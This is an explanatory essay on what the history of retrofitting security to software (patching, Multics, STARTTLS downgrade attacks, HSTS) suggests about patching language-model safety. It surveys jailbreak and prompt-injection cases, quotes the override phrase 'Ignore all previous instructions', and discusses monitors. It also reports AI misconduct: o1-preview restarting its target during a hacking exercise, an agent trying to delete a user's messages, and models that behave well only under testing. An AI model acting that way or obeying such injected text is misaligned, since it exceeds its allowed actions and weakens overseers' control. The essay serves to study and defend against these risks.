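# What the history of adding security to old software teaches about patching the safety of AI models

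## What it means to add security or safety to a finished system

Computer security means stopping attackers from making a system do what its owner does not want. Engineers have often added it only after building the system. Web traffic was unencrypted at first, and email ran for years with no reliable check on who had sent a message. Programmers wrote much of the world's software in C, which lets a program write past the end of the memory reserved for it, and defences against this came later.

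Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work in a similar order. They first train a model on an enormous body of raw text, then train it to refuse harmful requests and put filters around it. Because of this similarity, some researchers expect model safety to repeat the history of software security. How well the comparison holds depends first on what developers add and what they add it to.

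### Retrofit, patch, mitigation and class elimination

A *retrofit* is a protection that engineers add to a system that was designed and put into use without it. Three other terms describe what a protection does rather than when engineers add it, and one small fault can illustrate them.

Suppose a program in C reserves room for 64 characters of a user's name, then copies in whatever the user types without checking the length. A 200-character name overwrites whatever the program keeps next to the reserved space. This is a buffer overflow, one kind of *memory error* (a fault that lets a program read or write memory it should not). If the overwritten memory holds the address of the program's next instruction, an attacker can choose the extra characters so that the computer jumps to the attacker's own instructions.

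A *patch* is a change that stops one known fault or attack, such as a line of code that rejects names longer than 64 characters. That line leaves every other unchecked copying operation in the program as it was, and the new check can itself be wrong. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) describes both problems in the operating systems of the time. One system had a copying routine that did not properly check addresses, so a user could overwrite part of the operating system and take control of the machine. Another system accepted an address only if it lay in the system's own memory. The attacker first made a call that caused the system to save some of the user's data there, including a jump instruction, and then made a second call that supplied the address of that instruction. The address passed the check, and the attacker's program resumed with the full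 powers of the operating system.

A *mitigation* leaves the underlying fault in place and makes it harder to exploit. For example, hardware can mark memory that holds data as non-executable. The overlong name still spills over, but the processor will not run instructions hidden in it. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) call this a very effective countermeasure and list it among the reasons overflows caused so little trouble for Multics, an operating system whose designers made security a primary goal from 1965. An attacker can still try to use the spilled characters in other ways, such as altering the data that control the program's existing instructions.

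*Class elimination* is a change that makes a whole kind of fault impossible in the part of the system it covers. If the programmer rewrites the example in a memory-safe language such as Python, neither an overlong name nor any other overlong input to the rewritten part can spill into neighbouring memory. Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, see only two long-term solutions to memory errors: memory-safe languages and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that the code is free of the fault. Multics came close to eliminating buffer overflows. Its language, PL/I, required a maximum length for every string of characters, and the compiled program cut longer strings to fit. Karger and Schell found essentially no buffer overflows in the published record of Multics security problems, but they say that the language and hardware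 made overflows much less likely, not impossible.

All three kinds of change can be retrofits. Adding one length check to a twenty-year-old C program is a retrofit, and so is rewriting the whole program in a safer language, though the rewrite takes far more work.

### Why protection usually comes late

Security researchers have long advised building security in from the start. Jha (2010), in *Retrofitting Legacy Code for Security*, observed that few systems built that way reach real use. Developers concentrate on functions and speed, which are more tangible than security, and then add protection to old code as the need arises, using ad hoc, manual methods that often leave it insecure.

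Once people are using a system, it is hard to replace. Anderson's panel, which wanted the US Air Force to develop new and secure systems, conceded that replacing the existing computers and their applications would not be feasible even if a certified secure system were already on sale. Some effort to secure the old machines was therefore necessary, if only as a stopgap. Even a small overhead can also discourage users from adopting a fix. Systems of the period left old data in storage that they then assigned to the next user. Erasing the data would have solved the problem, but it took machine time that most users were unwilling to give up.

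Adding protection to a finished system is also hard because existing applications must keep working under it. Honeywell, which made Multics, strengthened the system's access controls after an Air Force security evaluation and shipped the change to every customer, so application designers had to make their programs work with it. Makers of other operating systems sold such controls as options, and Karger and Schell report that many application developers for those systems did not know the options existed.

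### The case against "penetrate and patch"

The classic objection to adding security to a finished system comes from the US Air Force in the early 1970s. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) traces the worry to time-sharing, a 1960s technique that let many people use one computer at once, with all their programs and data in its memory together. The Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share machines. In 1972 Major Roger Schell commissioned a study of how to do this safely, and the consultant James P. Anderson wrote up the findings of its expert panel.

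*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports that its panel saw little chance of making a system secure by retrofit unless the designers had planned for security from the beginning. The main volume calls patching known faults "futile" for this purpose. It also gives the panel's estimates of what each approach would cost a system's owner and what it would then cost a malicious user to break in.

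| What the owner does | Cost to the owner, per system | Estimated cost of breaking in |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $3,000 |
| Repairs the known faults | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rewrites selected parts | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Redesigns and rewrites everything | $10 million | Blocked |

By these figures, an owner who repairs known faults spends $100 for every dollar added to the attacker's costs. Selective rewriting lowers that to between $6 and $26. The numbers are estimates by people who were asking for money to build something new, and the word "blocked" describes a system that nobody had yet built. One comparison, however, rests on an actual trial. After a successful break-in, the owner and manufacturer of a large system made more than 250 changes to it, which took 10 to 15 person-years. A second team then broke in with less than one person-week of effort. The table's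 estimate had allowed the attacker up to three months, so if anything it overstated the benefit of patching.

Anderson's panel distinguished patching from retrofits that selectively rewrite weak parts on a better technical foundation, and it recommended a study of whether such rewriting was feasible. That recommendation was the most controversial within the panel, and the members had little hope for it.

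Schell supplied the reasoning behind the complaint, and later its name. In working notes from 1972, Schell, Downey and Popek (1973), in *Preliminary Notes on the Design of Secure Military Computer Systems*, argued that ad hoc fixes cannot make up for the lack of an underlying design method. By the end of the decade Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, was writing of the "penetrate and patch treadmill". He had taken part in several "tiger teams", authorised groups that try to break into a system in order to test it, and he drew his reasons from what they found:

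- New teams tend to find new holes, even after earlier teams have found all they could.
- Holes come from oversights in a difficult design problem, not from stupidity, so the people who write the fixes are likely to make oversights too.
- The defender must find every hole, while the attacker needs only one.

The Multics operating system checked whether a user's request was permitted before carrying it out, but the user could change the request between the two steps. Honeywell issued a new version that corrected every implementation flaw reported by a team that had broken into the system. The team then broke into the new version through a flaw that the corrections had introduced.

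Schell's alternative was the *security kernel*, a small core of software and hardware through which every access to information must pass. Anderson required such a mechanism to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyze and test completely. If the kernel meets these conditions, the rest of the operating system can contain any number of faults without exposing the data.

The 1972 critique is strong evidence about a demanding case. The Air Force needed to keep secrets from hostile users who could write and run their own programs on the machine, and most computer owners need less protection. Schell remarked that a company can rely partly on the law, whereas the military "cannot sue the KGB". He was also arguing for his own programme, which the Air Force had ordered stopped in 1976, and MacKenzie and Pottinger add that the market later undercut efforts to build systems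 with such strong guarantees. The kernel was therefore never tried as widely as patching. Its successes are also disputed. When Schell told a conference in 2013 that the techniques of the 1980s had produced bug-free software, a fellow panellist replied, in Cryptosmith's *The “Bug-Free Software” fallacy* (2013), that such software is merely too hard to patch, and that its owners protect it by adjusting its surroundings.

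### How developers make a language model and what they put around it

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, which determine what text it produces in response to an input. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes how developers set them. In *pretraining*, the model predicts the next word in passages from books, articles and web pages, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. After "four score and seven", for example, the most likely next word is "years". After pretraining, the weights contain information about a large fraction of human knowledge, including parts that a developer would rather not give every user.

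*Post-training*, which Rescorla calls fine-tuning, continues the process with a much smaller set of examples. The developer may train the model on sample conversations, or have people or other AI systems grade its answers and train it towards the better ones. Developers add safety training at this stage. Williams-King and colleagues describe them adding examples of requests that break the rules, along with the response the model should give.

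Other protections sit outside the model's weights. A *safeguard classifier* is a separate, smaller model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it scores as harmful. Permissions limit what a model can do through tools. The model only produces text, so to send an email or open a file, it outputs a structured request that names a tool. An ordinary program around the model, the agent wrapper, runs the tool and returns the result. The wrapper's designer decides which tools exist and what they may access. Rescorla describes current best practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do, which makes permissions largely a mitigation. They can also prevent particular actions. If no available tool can send email, the model cannot send any, whatever text it produces.

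Classifiers and permissions are clearly additions, because a developer can install, change or remove them without altering the weights. This also means they do not come with the weights. Anyone who downloads an *open-weight model*, one whose weights the developer has published, can run it without a classifier and can train it further.

It is harder to say whether post-training adds safety to a finished system. Williams-King and colleagues treat safety training as the equivalent of introducing security into an architecture at a late stage, and they expect the model to act on many more inputs than the training can cover. Safety training does come late, but a pretrained model is hardly a finished system. Rescorla calls it generally not very useful on its own and says that the later training is "essential to making a useful product". Post-training teaches a model to hold a conversation and follow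 instructions as well as to refuse. A new model also has no existing users who depend on a version without refusals. The first round of post-training therefore looks more like a late step in building the system than an addition to a finished one, although the pretrained model was formed without safety in view. There is a separate dispute about whether the safety training changes the model as deeply as the rest of post-training does.

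Later rounds of safety training are more like software patches. When users of a released model discover a *jailbreak*, an input that gets the model to do what its developer meant to prevent, the developer can patch the model by training it to resist that input. As with old software, the developer has a financial reason to patch the model rather than start again. Rescorla puts the initial training of a model in the tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, while further fine-tuning is relatively cheap.

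The analogy with code is loose even here. A programmer who patches the copying routine can point to the corrected line and say which inputs it now rejects, but a model has no such line. Rescorla writes that ordinary software is largely predictable, whereas nobody can reliably predict how a model will behave on new inputs, even ones very similar to those in its training. Training against one jailbreak may therefore stop many related ones, while a length check in one routine cannot protect another. The training may also miss a close paraphrase of the same jailbreak, so the developer has to test the model to find out what the training stops.

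### Durable protection and its signs

*Durable protection* keeps working against attackers who know how it works, without a new fix for each new attack. A period without known break-ins is poor evidence that protection is durable. Schell's example was Enigma, the cipher machine that Germany trusted throughout the Second World War while the British were reading its messages. Failed break-in attempts are only a little better as evidence, because the result depends on the attackers' skill.

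Once capable people have studied a protection, an observer can look for three signs of how well it holds up. The first is whether new attacks of the same kind keep appearing. The second is whether each new attack needs its own fix, as each unchecked copy in the C program does, or whether the existing protection already covers it. The third is how much money, time and skill an attacker needs to get through. The system with 250 repairs did badly on all three.

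The signs can also conflict. A mitigation may leave attacks possible for decades but make them much more expensive, and how much that helps depends on the attacker. Anderson's panel hoped selective rewriting would raise the cost of a break-in from $3,000 to $100,000. In 1972, the higher cost would have kept out most individuals but been a small expense for a foreign intelligence service.

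## Four views of what the security record implies for language models

Researchers who compare language models with older software have drawn four main conclusions from the history of retrofits. They disagree partly because they have different dangers in mind. Some worry most about users who jailbreak a model to get forbidden information. Others worry about *prompt injection*, in which a stranger plants text in an email or web page and a model that reads it mistakes the text for instructions. Still others worry that a model will learn aims its developer never intended, with no outsider involved.

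### Safety must be designed in

Williams-King and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, liken safety training to the attempts to secure internet routing. The internet consists of many networks with different owners, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. A network announces that it is the destination for a range of addresses. Its neighbours pass the announcement on, each adding one step, and traffic follows the shortest path. The protocol does not check whether announcements are true, so a network can announce a very short route to addresses it does not own, then divert or discard the traffic. Operators have done this by accident, and one such mistake sent traffic between points in the United States through China.

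Security researchers want networks to sign their announcements cryptographically, but a full redesign of the architecture would now be very expensive. Williams-King and colleagues conclude that systems with late security tend to keep unintended gaps. They expect a model to have gaps wherever its safety examples did not cover a case. GPT-4o refused when they asked in English what tools they would need to break into a car, and it refused a Japanese version too. When they added a Japanese sentence asking for the answer in English, it listed a hammer, a crowbar and a screwdriver. They suggest that the safety training had examples in each language but none that crossed between them. The example is imperfect because the Japanese version is about damaging a car, not breaking into one, but the model had refused the same wording without the extra sentence.

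Routing is one of six analogies in the paper, and two others concern attackers:

- **Prompt injection resembles a memory error.** Like the overlong name in a C program, a user's text can take control of a model, because it arrives in one string with the developer's instructions. By the authors' account, the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" overrode developers' instructions on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months.
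- **The search for jailbreaks resembles the search for zero-day exploits**, which are attacks the defender has never seen. Bloggers can maintain lists of working jailbreaks, while each defence takes substantial effort. The authors cite a comparison by Xu and colleagues (2024) of nine attacks and four defences, which found the defences "generally ineffective". A defender in this position cannot keep up by answering attacks one at a time, they argue, and has to shift the costs with a large investment in advance.

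The other three analogies concern models that go wrong on their own. The first compares network operators who announce false routes for their own benefit with *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well in a way its designers did not intend. During a hacking exercise in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview found that its target machine had failed to start. It scanned the network, found the service that ran the exercise's machines, and started the target itself. The second analogy concerns the risk that a model will behave well only while developers are testing it. Some malicious software already does something similar, staying harmless if it detects signs that it is on an analyst's test machine.

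Their last analogy is with software whose failure would be catastrophic. They report that professional code typically has 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines, while NASA spent about $30 million a year to get one 400,000-line program down to 0.01 per 1,000. A program of that length would typically have thousands of bugs, but at NASA's rate it would have about four. They take this as a reason to use formal methods, which provide mathematical guarantees, for very powerful AI.

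They make two predictions from the analogies. The first is that attackers will keep winning until developers adopt more principled defences, because jailbreaks are easy to create and natural language offers so many ways to phrase one. The second is that it will be challenging to keep control of models in the long run and to write reward functions that produce what people want. Neither prediction has a date or a threshold. The first is still testable, since it would fail if developers made jailbreaks rare and hard to create through further rounds of training and filtering alone. It is hard to see what would refute the second, which says only that these tasks will be challenging.

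One practitioner's experience supports removing whole classes of fault. elspood (2022), in *Security Mindset*, describes testing one organisation every year and reporting the same cross-site scripting fault each time. Such a fault lets an attacker's code run in another visitor's browser. The organisation kept writing more complicated filters against the attacks in the latest report, but it never encoded text correctly before displaying it, which would have stopped all of them. elspood later looked for ways to make it impossible for developers to introduce particular faults, and found scalable methods for roughly 80% of web vulnerabilities.

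elspood nevertheless recommends keeping lists of known attacks. The software industry needed many failed fixes for cross-site scripting before people understood the right one, so years of patching may be how engineers discover the design that makes patching unnecessary. elspood doubts that AI researchers will get so many chances, because the first real failure of a very powerful system could be fatal. That is a reason for pessimism about losing control of such a system, but it applies much less to jailbreaks, which supply examples in abundance.

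Williams-King and colleagues describe one principled design in which the model must supply a proof that its proposed action is harmless, and a simple program checks the proof. Nobody needs to understand how the model found the proof. The checker has much the same job as Schell's security kernel, a small component that people can verify even if the rest of the system goes wrong. The hard part is stating what the model must prove, because "harmless" depends on human intentions, which are difficult to formalise. Other researchers would accept an estimated limit on the probability of harm. These are research proposals, and Williams-King and colleagues name no general-purpose model built this way.

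They do allow one kind of retrofit. If replacing an insecure network costs too much, engineers can build a secure layer on top of it. One example is TLS, the standard protocol that encrypts web connections and proves the server's identity. A network that hijacks the route between two computers using TLS receives data it cannot read.

### Repeated patching raises the attacker's cost

Microsoft's AI red team, a modern counterpart of Schell's tiger teams, had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) conclude from this work, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, that securing AI systems "will never be complete". They argue that an attacker with enough resources can break into any system, so the practical aim of security is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain.

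They think language models have the same limit. They cite a theoretical result that, for any output a model has some chance of producing, a long enough prompt exists that will elicit it. Training a model to refuse therefore makes jailbreaks harder but not impossible. The result doesn't show how hard such a prompt is to find, which is what matters if the aim is to make attacks harder. In early 2025 the team judged that most models took little effort to jailbreak. One model usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the team wrote the same kind of instructions on an image.

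Bullwinkel and colleagues propose a remedy called the *break-fix cycle*. A red team attacks the model, developers adjust it, and the team attacks again, until the model withstands a wide range of attacks. Microsoft prepared its Phi-3 models in this way. The cycle resembles the penetrate-and-patch approach that Schell criticised, and Bullwinkel and colleagues accept one of his complaints, that a fix can introduce a new weakness. They suggest that repeated attack and repair may therefore work better than a single round.

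Repeated patching may also be less futile for models than it was for the operating systems of the 1970s, because training can generalise in a way that a corrected line of code cannot. Microsoft post-trained its Phi-3.5 models only in English, but when the red team tested them in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, the refusals and resistance to jailbreaks had carried over surprisingly well. This suggests the opposite of the Japanese example from Williams-King and colleagues. Neither result is conclusive, because the Japanese example rests on a single prompt and the Phi-3.5 result on three widely used languages.

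Bullwinkel and colleagues expect prompt injection to follow the path of the buffer overflow, which they regard as largely contained since the early 2000s, though never eliminated. They attribute that containment to added layers of defence and to designs that put security first. Williams-King and colleagues cite the same history as an example of an arms race that defenders have not won.

The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025), in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, likewise does not expect a single brilliant idea to solve AI safety. He argues for *defence in depth*, which combines several imperfect protections so that one may stop an attack that gets past another. Developers have to put much of this in place early. For instance, finding a software fault does little good unless the maker can already send signed updates to its customers. Adoption is also slow. Researchers knew in 1996 of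 weaknesses in MD5, a function for computing short fingerprints of data, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020.

Barak prioritizes detection over refusal. Schell had observed that an attacker needs only one hole, and this is true of refusals, since a user can keep rephrasing a request until one version works. With monitoring, the attacker has to avoid detection every time. If a monitor has an independent one-in-twenty chance of detecting each malicious query, an attacker who needs fifty tries will be caught more than 90% of the time. A developer can also flag a suspicious biology question for investigation without refusing it, so the many people who ask for good reasons still get an answer. Monitoring does reduce privacy, as Barak acknowledges. Developers also can't monitor open-weight models that people run on their own machines.

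The main weakness of gradual improvement is that it is slow. Barak notes that commercial aviation took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled roughly a hundredfold, and he does not think AI developers have 50 years. Learning from failures also requires that the early failures be survivable.

### The model cannot be fully secured, so limit the damage

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), doubts that developers will ever fix prompt injection completely, or even as thoroughly as they can fix SQL injection, a similar-looking fault in database software. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), he gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model whether a CV meets a job's requirements. The candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it in the CV. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as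 one stretch of text, with no built-in boundary between them.

He prefers to compare the model to a *confused deputy*, a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable", so a designer should assume that anyone whose text the model reads could gain control of all its tools. Security then depends mainly on ordinary code that restricts what the tools can do.

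David C endorses a rule, from an online discussion, that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email should therefore have access only to tools its owner would give the stranger.

He still recommends training and other techniques that make an attack less likely to succeed. He is wary of filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can always reword the instruction. He also advises developers to log failed tool calls, because attackers will probably need several attempts. If the remaining risk is too high for an application, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong technology for it.

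Rescorla, who edited TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, gives similar advice about AI agents, which are models that act through tools. He adds that it applies even when nobody is attacking, and cites an agent that tried to delete all the messages of a Meta employee who worked on AI safety. An agent's actions begin as text, so a harmful action is a bad output sent to a program instead of a reader. Because developers cannot reliably prevent bad outputs, they cannot reliably prevent bad actions by training alone.

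The great advantage of this approach is that a better jailbreak does not weaken the protection. Rescorla describes a simple agent that arranges meetings using two tools, one to check when people are free and one to send invitations. An attacker who gained complete control of the agent could learn about people's schedules and send unwanted invitations, but no prompt could make it transfer money, provided the tools worked as intended.

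Restrictions also make an agent less useful, since people add tools so that it can do more. Some tools, such as one that runs any command on the user's computer, are so broad that you can't limit the damage they can do without losing much of their usefulness.

Permissions do not help when the answer itself is harmful, such as instructions for making a weapon. Rescorla rates existing guardrails as modestly effective for models that people use over the internet, but he doubts that jailbreaking will become hard in the near future, if ever. Users of an open-weight model can also reverse its safety training with little loss of ability, and the developer cannot withdraw the model once it is public. Rescorla concludes that society will have to manage the effects of misuse because it cannot prevent sophisticated users from misusing models.

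### Security is the wrong model for alignment

*Alignment* is the task of giving an AI system the aims and behaviour its developers intend. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that the training part of this task is not a security problem. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to end humanity and recommends a "security mindset", roughly the habit of asking how a design could fail or how someone could make it fail. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents the idea through a fictional conversation between a philanthropist and a security professional.

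Pope mainly argues that nobody is trying to defeat the training. A security product might block 99% of new attacks at first, but soon block almost none as attackers study it and change their methods. If a training method produces a model with good values 99% of the time, that rate should hold the next time a developer uses it, because nothing in the training process adapts to get around the method.

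He adds that developers could improve on 99% by training several models and having them check one another. If three models each had an independent 1% chance of turning out badly, all three would turn out badly about once in a million attempts. The checks would add much less if the failures had a common cause, such as the same misleading training data.

Pope also doubts that intuitions from security apply to machine learning. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a neural network, or add together the changes from separate training runs, and the model often still works. Similar changes to a cryptographic protocol would usually break it or create a serious vulnerability. Security researchers also get clear evidence when they have broken something, while alignment researchers often disagree about what a failure means. Some, though not Pope, regard jailbreaks as proof that current training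 cannot align a model.

Pope accepts that released models have adversaries. He wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT's alignment quickly failed against a clever user, although it held in the vast majority of ordinary conversations. He replies that the user, not the model, was looking for the weakness. Extreme pain or starvation could make any person act badly, yet nobody concludes that all people have bad values. He thinks the important question is whether a system seeks out the conditions that would corrupt it or tries to avoid them.

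Critics answer that a neutral training procedure may still produce a hostile model. Training searches for a model that scores well on a given set of examples. If the examples or the scoring have a loophole, the search may find a capable model that exploits it, and the developer then faces an adversary. Critics conclude that developers need a security mindset when they choose what to train for, before any hostile system exists. Pope agrees that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, but he thinks the possibility does not make present work adversarial, and that researchers should aim for methods that avoid creating a hostile system. The two sides differ mainly over how easily ordinary training produces a hostile system.

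If Pope is right, analogies with security provide little evidence about whether developers can give models good values. He says little against the prediction about jailbreaks.

### Where the views agree and where they divide

A developer could follow much of this advice at once, by training a model against known jailbreaks, monitoring its use, restricting its tools and funding research on better designs. The views also overlap. Bullwinkel and colleagues tell designers to assume that a model given untrusted input may produce any output, which is also the basis of David C's advice. Barak wants developers to build safety in at every stage, including training. Williams-King and colleagues accept a secure layer over an insecure core, and strict permissions are one way to build such a layer around a model.

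They disagree about what each measure will achieve, and so about where developers should put their effort. If Williams-King and colleagues are right, another round of training against jailbreaks gains little time. If Bullwinkel and colleagues are right, a developer who neglects such rounds while waiting for a provably safe design leaves users less protected than they could be. David C's advice may mean not building some products. Several questions divide them:

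1. Can a protection last while the old, unprotected mode remains available? The web faced this problem when it adopted TLS.
2. Is it enough to make attacks harder while the underlying fault remains? Williams-King and colleagues and the Microsoft team draw opposite lessons from memory errors in C.
3. What happens when a fix depends on many separate organisations adopting it? Secure routing has this difficulty, as does email authentication. Permissions for AI agents may have it too, since the builders of each application must set them.
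4. Do the retrofits that lasted have anything in common that the developer of a model could copy?
5. Can developers make a model separate instructions from data? Williams-King and colleagues list this among the solutions worth borrowing from security, while David C doubts that anyone can do it completely.
6. Does safety training change a model deeply enough to last, or does it mainly cover the kinds of request in its examples?
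7. Have patches to released models, including Anthropic's, made jailbreaks more expensive, or have attackers kept pace?
8. How much of the security record applies when there is no attacker, as Pope says of training?

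## Can the old insecure mode be left running? The case of TLS

Williams-King and colleagues use TLS as their example of a secure layer that engineers can add over an insecure network. How well TLS has worked has depended heavily on how it was added. Merget, Erinola and colleagues describe two ways of adding it in *Opossum Attack*.

Both methods involve *ports*, the numbered channels on which a server accepts connections. In the first method, called *implicit TLS*, engineers open a new port where every connection uses TLS from the first byte. The web works this way, with plain HTTP on port 80 and its encrypted form, HTTPS, on port 443. In the second, they keep the old port, and each connection begins in plain text and switches to TLS if both computers support it. Email programs request the switch with the command STARTTLS.

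STARTTLS lets a server offer encryption without cutting off older programs, which never request it and continue in plain text. Plain text is then a *fallback*, the old unprotected mode that a system returns to when the protected one is unavailable. In a *downgrade attack*, an attacker forces a system back to the weaker mode, which may be possible here by making encryption look unavailable when it isn't.

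### How an attacker suppresses STARTTLS

Suppose Alice sends an email from a café. Her mail program, the client, passes the message to her provider's server using SMTP, a protocol that began as plain text. An attacker on the café's unencrypted Wi-Fi can read and change whatever passes between the two. Hoffman (2002), in *SMTP Service Extension for Secure SMTP over Transport Layer Security*, sets out the normal exchange and explains how to sabotage it. A shortened version looks like this:

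| Step | Normal connection | With an attacker in between |
|---|---|---|
| Server greets the client | `220 mail.example.org ready` | `220 mail.example.org ready` |
| Client requests a list of features | `EHLO laptop.example.com` | `EHLO laptop.example.com` |
| List that reaches the client | `250-8BITMIME`<br>`250-STARTTLS`<br>`250 DSN` | `250-8BITMIME`<br>`250 DSN` |
| Client's next command | `STARTTLS` | `MAIL FROM:<alice@example.com>` |
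| Server's reply | `220 Go ahead` | `250 OK` |
| Result | TLS starts, and the email travels encrypted | The email travels in plain text |

By deleting one line, the attacker has made the server look to the client exactly like one that never supported TLS. If the client is set to encrypt only when possible, it never starts TLS, so the attacker doesn't have to break it. The client sends the message unencrypted, and Alice sees no error.

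Hoffman's standard requires mail software to have a setting that refuses to send mail to chosen servers without TLS. But it forbids public mail servers from requiring TLS when other servers deliver mail to them, because that would have cut off every server without TLS. A strict rule between servers would also reject legitimate mail, because many servers have invalid or expired certificates and no user is present to decide whether to continue.

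Optional encryption still protects against an eavesdropper who only listens, but it does little against someone who can alter traffic. A 2015 survey by Zakir Durumeric and colleagues found more than 426 independently run networks that were removing STARTTLS from their customers' connections. Two newer standards, DANE and MTA-STS, let the owner of a domain announce outside the mail connection that its server supports TLS. A sending server that checks the announcement will no longer send mail unencrypted just because the STARTTLS line is missing.

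### More than 40 faults in the switch

In *Why TLS is better without STARTTLS*, Poddebniak, Ising and colleagues (2021) tested whether a mail client that insists on TLS is as safe from all this as it should be. They built a toolkit with more than 100 test cases and a fake mail server that sent clients the replies an attacker could substitute. They used it to test 28 email clients, each set to its most secure STARTTLS option with strict certificate checks. They also examined 23 mail servers.

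The researchers reported over 40 faults. Only 3 of the 28 clients had no problem specific to STARTTLS, and the researchers got 15 of the 28 to fall back to plain text and leak sensitive data such as sent emails and drafts. Ten of those 15 failed against simple variants of the deletion attack. The Gmail app for Android, for instance, protected the user's password but uploaded emails unencrypted.

The other five failed because of a conflict between two features of IMAP, a protocol for reading mail. An IMAP server can open with the greeting PREAUTH, which means the user is already logged in, but the standard forbids STARTTLS after login. An attacker who forges the greeting therefore leaves a client with no permitted way to start encryption. The safe clients either closed the connection or broke the rule and sent STARTTLS anyway, so clients that followed the standard closely were more likely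 to be vulnerable.

The most dangerous fault was in the servers. It let an attacker with an account on the same server steal another user's password without breaking any encryption:

1. The attacker intercepts the victim's connection and opens a separate one to the server. In a single packet, the attacker sends STARTTLS and some extra commands, which log in to the attacker's own account and begin an email to the attacker.
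2. A faulty server holds the extra commands in its buffer, the memory for incoming data, while TLS starts.
3. The attacker passes the victim's encrypted traffic through unchanged. The server processes the leftover commands first, as if they had arrived over the encrypted connection.
4. The victim's client sends its username and password. The server treats them as the text of the email and delivers them to the attacker.

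Wietse Venema, who wrote the Postfix mail server, described this fault in 2011. The repair is simple, since the server only has to make sure the buffer is empty before it starts TLS, as *Summarizing Known Attacks on Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram TLS (DTLS)* explains (Sheffer, Holz and Saint-Andre, 2015). But the programmers of every mail server had to know about the problem and add the step. In 2021, Poddebniak and colleagues found that only 7 of their 23 servers had never had the fault. They also scanned about 15.7 million mail servers on the internet and found it in 321,254 of them, or 2%. The makers of one server, Courier, had fixed it for IMAP, but their fix for another mail protocol, POP3, did not work. The reverse fault, in which a client accepts leftover replies from before the switch, affected 17 of the 28 clients.

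A connection that uses TLS from the first byte has no plain-text stage, so an attacker has no feature list to edit, no greeting to forge and no way to carry plain text over into the encrypted session. None of the 40-odd faults would exist if clients and servers used only implicit TLS. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers counted a fault only if using implicit TLS exclusively would have prevented it. They left out errors that are equally likely under both methods, such as mistakes in reading malformed messages. When they checked how clients handled bad certificates, those that made mistakes under STARTTLS also made them under implicit TLS. The study is therefore little evidence of how many faults implicit TLS has, but it shows that switching from plain text to TLS mid-connection added a large group of new ones.

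The word "exclusively" matters because an attacker can plant the extra commands on a server's STARTTLS port, then redirect a connection meant for the same server's implicit TLS port to it. Alice can set her client to use implicit TLS and still lose her password because her provider left the older method running for other people. In a summary of their findings, Poddebniak and colleagues warn that no client setting protects against a faulty server.

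Merget and colleagues later found that offering both methods can be dangerous even when programmers make no mistakes. HTTP also has a little-used command for upgrading a plain connection to TLS. After such an upgrade, the server's first encrypted reply answers the upgrade request, but a browser using HTTPS expects the first reply to answer its own request. An attacker can send an upgrade request and then connect the victim's browser to the waiting server. The browser and server are then one reply out of step, so the browser can receive a different file from the one it requested, as Böck (2025) explains in *Opossum attack / Opportunistic HTTP (RFC 2817) insecure*. Technology Innovation Institute's *Opossum Attack* (2025) attributes the flaw to the standards themselves.

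These attacks are hard to carry out at scale because the attacker must control part of the network path. Poddebniak and colleagues expected mainly targeted attacks and reported that developers had fixed most of the faults. After they published, others found similar faults in more software, including curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. STARTTLS does poorly by the signs of durable protection set out earlier, because new attacks of the same kind keep appearing and each program needs its own fix.

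Internet standards bodies once discouraged separate encrypted ports for email. *Cleartext Considered Obsolete* (Moore and Newman, 2018) reversed that advice, but in 2021 Microsoft and Apple still did not support implicit TLS for sending mail through their services. No standard form of implicit TLS existed for mail between servers, so operators could not turn off STARTTLS there without giving up encryption.

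### How the web made encryption the expected mode

The web had a separate encrypted port from the 1990s, but it also had an unencrypted fallback. When someone typed "example.com", the browser first tried plain HTTP, and the site redirected it to the HTTPS address. An attacker who intercepted the first request could connect securely to the site while showing the user unencrypted copies of its pages. The security researcher Moxie Marlinspike introduced this attack, *SSL stripping*, in 2009. Sheffer and colleagues point out that it works only if the browser begins with plain HTTP.

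The usual defence is HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), which became a standard in 2012. Over a secure connection, a site sends the browser an instruction to use only HTTPS with it for a stated period, often a year or more. The browser stores the instruction and, until it expires, changes every HTTP request for the site to HTTPS before sending it. Deleting a line on the network then achieves nothing, because the browser already has the rule. The first visit is still exposed, so browsers also come with a list of sites that have asked for the rule.

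HSTS helps only once a site supports HTTPS, which requires a certificate, a signed statement from a recognised authority that an encryption key belongs to the site. Certificates usually cost money and had to be installed by hand until Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority, opened to the public in December 2015 and offered free certificates that could be installed automatically. Browser makers also discouraged plain HTTP, and from July 2018 Chrome labelled every HTTP page "Not Secure".

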